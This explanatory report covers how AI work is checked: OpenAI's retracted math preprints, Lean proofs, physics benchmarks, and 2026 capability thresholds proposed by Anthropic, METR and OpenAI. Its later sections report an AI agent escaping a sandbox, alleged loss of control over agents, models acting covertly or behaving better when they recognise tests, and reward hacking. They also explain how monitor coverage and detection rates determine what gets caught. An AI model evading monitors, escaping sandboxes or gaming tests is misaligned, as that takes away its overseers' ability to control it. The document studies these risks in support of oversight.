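OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

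It is unclear whether a person or another model found the sign error. None of the three manuscripts had released Lean code, so checking such code could not have revealed it. A complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake, because Lean's kernel checks every sign. It would also have protected the other two manuscripts, because Lean checks any earlier result that a proof uses.

The quick withdrawal shows that somebody could still find an error in this work, but it doesn't show how many errors remain. About 400 manuscripts had no Lean code, and mathematicians may not have read most of them closely by the time of the withdrawal. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

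Lean code does not guarantee that the other manuscripts are correct either. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining proofs will fail, but stresses that nobody had yet done all the necessary checks on many of them.

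### When the experts' answers were wrong

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for most of their work, so they often test AI by comparing its answers with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers asked for answers that were numerical, so that a program could grade them, and hard to guess.

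GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right with web search and 46 without it. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected one.

Mistakes in an answer key limit what a test can measure. If the key were wrong on 4 of 50 problems, a perfect model would score only 46, and an observer might conclude that people could still find errors in its work. Here the disagreement showed the experts where to look again, since two independent calculations that give different numbers cannot both be right.

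Agreement is less informative because both sides may have made the same mistake. The experts sometimes used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their answers were not always independent of AI.

The better models' mistakes were also harder to notice. Two of the weaker models used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime in a problem about four dimensions, which an expert would probably have spotted. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems with web access, made subtler mistakes, such as taking starting values from a relevant paper when the question had specified different ones. These are only a few examples, but they suggest why a reviewer who can catch a weak model's errors may miss a stronger one's.

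*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a correct numerical answer does not establish that the analytical argument behind it is valid. Two mistakes can cancel out, or a method may work for the values in the question and fail for others.

### Certainty without understanding

Someone who has checked the formal statement and run the proof through Lean can be almost certain that a theorem is true without having any idea why. An expert might also understand the whole strategy of a 50-page proof and still miss a wrong sign on page 31.

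Finding errors in a system's work is a different ability from understanding it, so a definition of AGI based on human oversight has to specify which ability people must lose before the system qualifies. In parts of mathematics, AI may already do work that people can no longer understand, but computer-checked proofs do not bring it closer to the point where people can't find its errors.

The weakness of the understanding version is that human specialists would meet it too. Most mathematicians cannot follow most papers outside their own field, and nobody concludes that the authors have superhuman intelligence. The definition would have to require that even the leading specialists could not understand the work after long study. The October manuscripts are too recent for anyone to know whether they meet this requirement.

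Many mathematicians care about understanding for its own sake. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for the work. The group wants science to centre on human understanding, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

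Understanding a proof also helps people see whether its method would work on other problems and whether its argument is new, which a proof checker cannot do for them. The newsletter writer mvidmar reports that the mathematician Steven Miller alleged that an AI-generated proof reused an argument from his 2016 paper without credit. Miller noticed the resemblance by reading the proof, and Lean would have accepted the proof whether or not he was right.

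Even the formal check requires a person to understand what the statement means. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into formal code but fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library would affect every later theorem that used it, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

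### Work that has no proof checker

Formal checking works only when somebody can write down exactly what a correct result is, which is possible for some software. In the past, proving software correct usually took too much work to be practical. Langley cites the seL4 project, whose engineers spent about ten times as long proving their software correct as they did designing and writing it. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require.

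The specification can still be wrong, just as a theorem's statement can. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of customers, and specifies only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification. The company also has to specify that the output contains the same customers as the input.

For most other work, a program can check only some parts of the result.

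| Work | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the formal statement matches the theorem |
| Software with a formal specification | Whether the code meets the specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| A physics calculation | Whether the number matches another calculation | Whether the argument is valid and the theory fits the world |
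| Legal advice | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the cases support the advice |
| A medical diagnosis | Whether test results fall within normal ranges | What is causing the symptoms |
| Economic policy | Whether the sums add up | How people will respond, and which outcomes are worth having |

A better proof checker would not help with diagnosing a patient or predicting the effects of a policy. The right diagnosis depends on facts about the patient, and a policy's effects depend on what millions of people decide to do. A model could prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but doctors and officials would still have to find out whether the assumptions were true.

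Benchmarks tend to favour work that is easy to check. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a collection of 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, includes only problems whose solutions can be checked comparatively clearly. Chandra and colleagues also needed answers they could verify, and found suitable problems harder to construct in some areas of physics than in others. Success on these problems is therefore weak evidence of how well AI performs, or how well people can oversee it, on work that has no clear check.

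Choosing what to work on is one such area. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents asked to suggest new physics problems concentrate on details people find uninteresting. They also say agents are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They could not quantify either weakness, and acknowledge that other researchers might have had different experiences.

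## Thresholds AI companies applied or proposed in 2026

A company that ties a safeguard to a capability threshold has to decide whether its own models have crossed it, often before anyone outside the company has used them. In 2026, Anthropic had to judge how much AI was speeding up its research, and OpenAI proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text and whether people can still monitor what it does. None of these thresholds defines AGI, but like a definition of AGI, each requires deciding what units to measure in, where to set the pass mark and who judges the result.

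### Anthropic's threshold for research speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models improve. The version that took effect in July 2026 contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
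- AI's own work on the research is a plausible cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

Better AI could speed up the research that produces even better AI, leaving people less time to study each model before the next one. METR calls the threshold for this an early-warning threshold. Because a warning has to come before the danger to be useful, a company can cross the threshold while the risk from its current models is still low.

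In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company was adding to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was an acceleration factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

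Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Even with a margin of error of only 0.2, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.77 to 2.17. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The private evidence was too uncertain to support the firm no in the public wording.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

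### Estimating the acceleration

Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey to estimate how much AI speeds up research. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. For example, a programmer might remember how quickly a model wrote some code but forget how long it took to fix.

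For its next assessment, METR sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. Their combined work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

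The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if they had risen 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Indicator in Anthropic's private report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
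| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

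The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest rate the company had sustained. If Anthropic had sustained a rate 20 percent above that average for part of the period, a 1.9-fold acceleration would fall to about 1.6-fold.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old rate, which falls short of a rule that requires AI alone to double it. The rule Cotra describes is easier to meet, because total progress has to double but AI only has to be a plausible cause.

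AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks. Progress on less clearly specified work may have been slower.

Anthropic had published a different measure in September, reporting that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). This share does not directly show how much faster the work gets done. If AI took over 26 percent of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, the same staff would get only 1.35 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.74). For output to double, AI would also have to make people about 1.5 times as fast at the rest.

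### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the researchers' speed

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. Suppose each contributes one doubling a year, for a total of two. To get four doublings a year without adding computing power any faster, better methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra estimates this speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused are uncertain.

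Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling research speed takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and need more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

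Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the formula. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, tripling the research speed would take only about five times as much labour. Still, it seems much easier to double the speed of researchers' work than to double the pace at which the capabilities of their models improve. On Cotra's figures, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold based on researchers' work well before it came close to the one in its policy.

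### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

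Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rivals move faster. This concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its research speed might help competitors do the same, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

METR published its AECI estimates, so outsiders can argue about whether progress has doubled, which is one of the threshold's two conditions. But Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the continuing acceleration. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement about the other condition.

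Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Still, the public learned only through METR's access that Anthropic was less certain in its private report than in its public one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could also have asked for an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not and thinks it should next time.

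### How perplexity works

OpenAI has proposed a measure that is much easier to calculate. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, or chunk of text. To test it, the developer takes text the model has not seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

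loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's average uncertainty equaled that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

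In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on internal code that it keeps out of its training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.7.

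These small differences add up over a long text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. If so, better prediction should indicate greater capability in general. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on common limits based on loss, which measures a model's prediction error, and other measurements. The companies would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does.

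Loss has some advantages over a benchmark. Once a model scores 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark cannot measure further improvement, but loss can keep falling as later models get better at predicting text. A developer can also measure loss before the later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, criticizes the proposal but calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

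Another possible limit is the amount of computing power used in training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power alone would not capture that gain in efficiency.

Nobody knows beforehand which abilities will appear at which loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected when he saw OpenAI's chart. OpenAI could connect a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics only after a model had produced some. A company that agreed to stop at 0.70 would be partly guessing about what a model with that loss could do.

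Perplexity also compares models only with one another, unlike an IQ score, which compares a person with other people. OpenAI's leaders call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but they want to limit how capable AI becomes "relative to people". Testing programmers on the same code would not provide much of a human baseline, because someone who can fix a difficult bug may be very bad at estimating the probability of the next token.

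Scores from different models are also not always comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, and for each the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 240. If one model divides the file into 300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other uses 250 longer tokens, its loss is 0.96. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

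Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen test data.

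### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) presented Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed Pachocki's openness, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall but not the scores themselves.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. The table shows some of the figures from Kaplan's reply listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

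| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. A limit that stopped companies from going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

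This argument is strong against using loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which would also use other measurements. Loss may also be more informative now than it was a year or two ago. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, but that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

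Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, since the loss depends on how they arrange the training and format the test. Gaming a limit would be easier than gaming a benchmark, because the developer would want its model to look worse. It could leave code like the test code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. An outside tester with a secret set of files might find the model surprisingly bad at predicting code but could not tell what the developer planned to do next. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter this.

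If companies could not improve pretraining beyond a certain point, even honest ones would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief reports. One danger is that a model trained on rewards may learn to get them in ways its developer did not intend. Whether companies would switch depends on what else the agreement covered. A second limit on capability after all training would remove much of the incentive.

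Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these would cover more of what matters than loss does. But Anthropic's trouble with the 1.97 figure shows how hard it is to turn a measure of research speedup into a clear yes or no.

### A limit that depends on monitoring

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can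 still monitor what models do.

This resembles the definition of AGI as the point where people can no longer find a system's errors, but monitoring a model is different from checking its answers. A mathematician might be unable to follow a model's proof while an engineer could easily see which files the model opened and which websites it visited. People might also spot every mistake in an agent's finished work without knowing that the agent had copied a password while doing it.

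If a limit loosens as monitoring improves, the same model could be over it in January and under it in June because people had built better monitoring tools in between. This suits a safety rule meant to keep capability from getting ahead of control, but it would make no sense in a definition of intelligence.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that didn't. To turn their idea into a test, a company might hide 200 forbidden actions among 10,000 agent runs. It could require its monitors to catch at least 190 of them within ten minutes and wrongly flag no more than 100 of the other runs. Somebody would have to justify each number. Ten minutes, for example, may be soon enough to stop an agent from finishing a long experiment but too late to stop it from deleting a database.

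The company would also have to decide whether AI tools could do most of the monitoring. If people reviewed only the runs an AI had flagged, the test would show whether the whole monitoring system worked, but not whether people could still monitor the model without AI help.

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin reports that it did so after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The pause shows that a company can stop work on judgement alone, without a numerical threshold. But people had noticed the escape, and an unnoticed gap in monitoring would not have led to a pause.

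Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for an outside enforcer. Altman connected Pachocki's proposal to a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to set safety standards, and that accord might provide a forum for discussing limits. So far, authorities have mostly become involved after the fact. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing.

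### What Anthropic measures about its own agents

Anthropic started publishing measurements of oversight before OpenAI proposed its limit. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three sets of figures. They cover how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its AI agents' actions, and how the company divides up its computing power.

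The oversight figures cover Anthropic's ability to monitor and intervene in what agents do on its own systems, but not agents that customers run elsewhere. They also count only actions, so they would miss the mistake if an agent opened only files it was allowed to open but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after an action from measures that can block one. Automated monitors may review an agent's activity later, after any damage has occurred. Sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes and programs that block suspicious actions can prevent some of that damage.

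The share of actions a company monitors does not show how many harmful actions it catches. In a hypothetical example, agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and monitors review 99 percent of all actions. If the harmful actions are spread evenly, the monitors review 99 of them. If they detect 60 percent of those, they catch about 59 and miss about 41. Raising coverage to 100 percent would catch less than one more on average, while raising the detection rate to 90 percent at the original coverage would bring the total caught to about 89. An outsider judging the oversight would need to know the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the typical delay as well as the coverage.

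Measuring the detection rate requires planted or independently confirmed cases, as in experiments on human reviewers. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as these. This would help most if the evaluators could run their own tests of the monitors instead of only checking Anthropic's calculations.

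### METR's October review

METR assessed some of Anthropic's evidence in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its feedback.

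Jurkovic and colleagues had much less access than the METR team that studied research speed, but they could publish everything they wrote, while the METR team had to leave out most of its best evidence. Outside evaluators may have to choose between greater access and greater freedom to publish.

In the reviewed section, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It thought catastrophic harm was likely to be mitigated if it came from unintended goals the company knew about, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it came from pervasive goals that nobody had noticed. It acknowledged that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believed, that such abilities might change suddenly as models grew, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so good test results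 are weaker evidence of how the model behaves in actual use.

An assurance that depends on models' limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, it has about half as long to produce better evidence about its monitoring before that assurance no longer holds.
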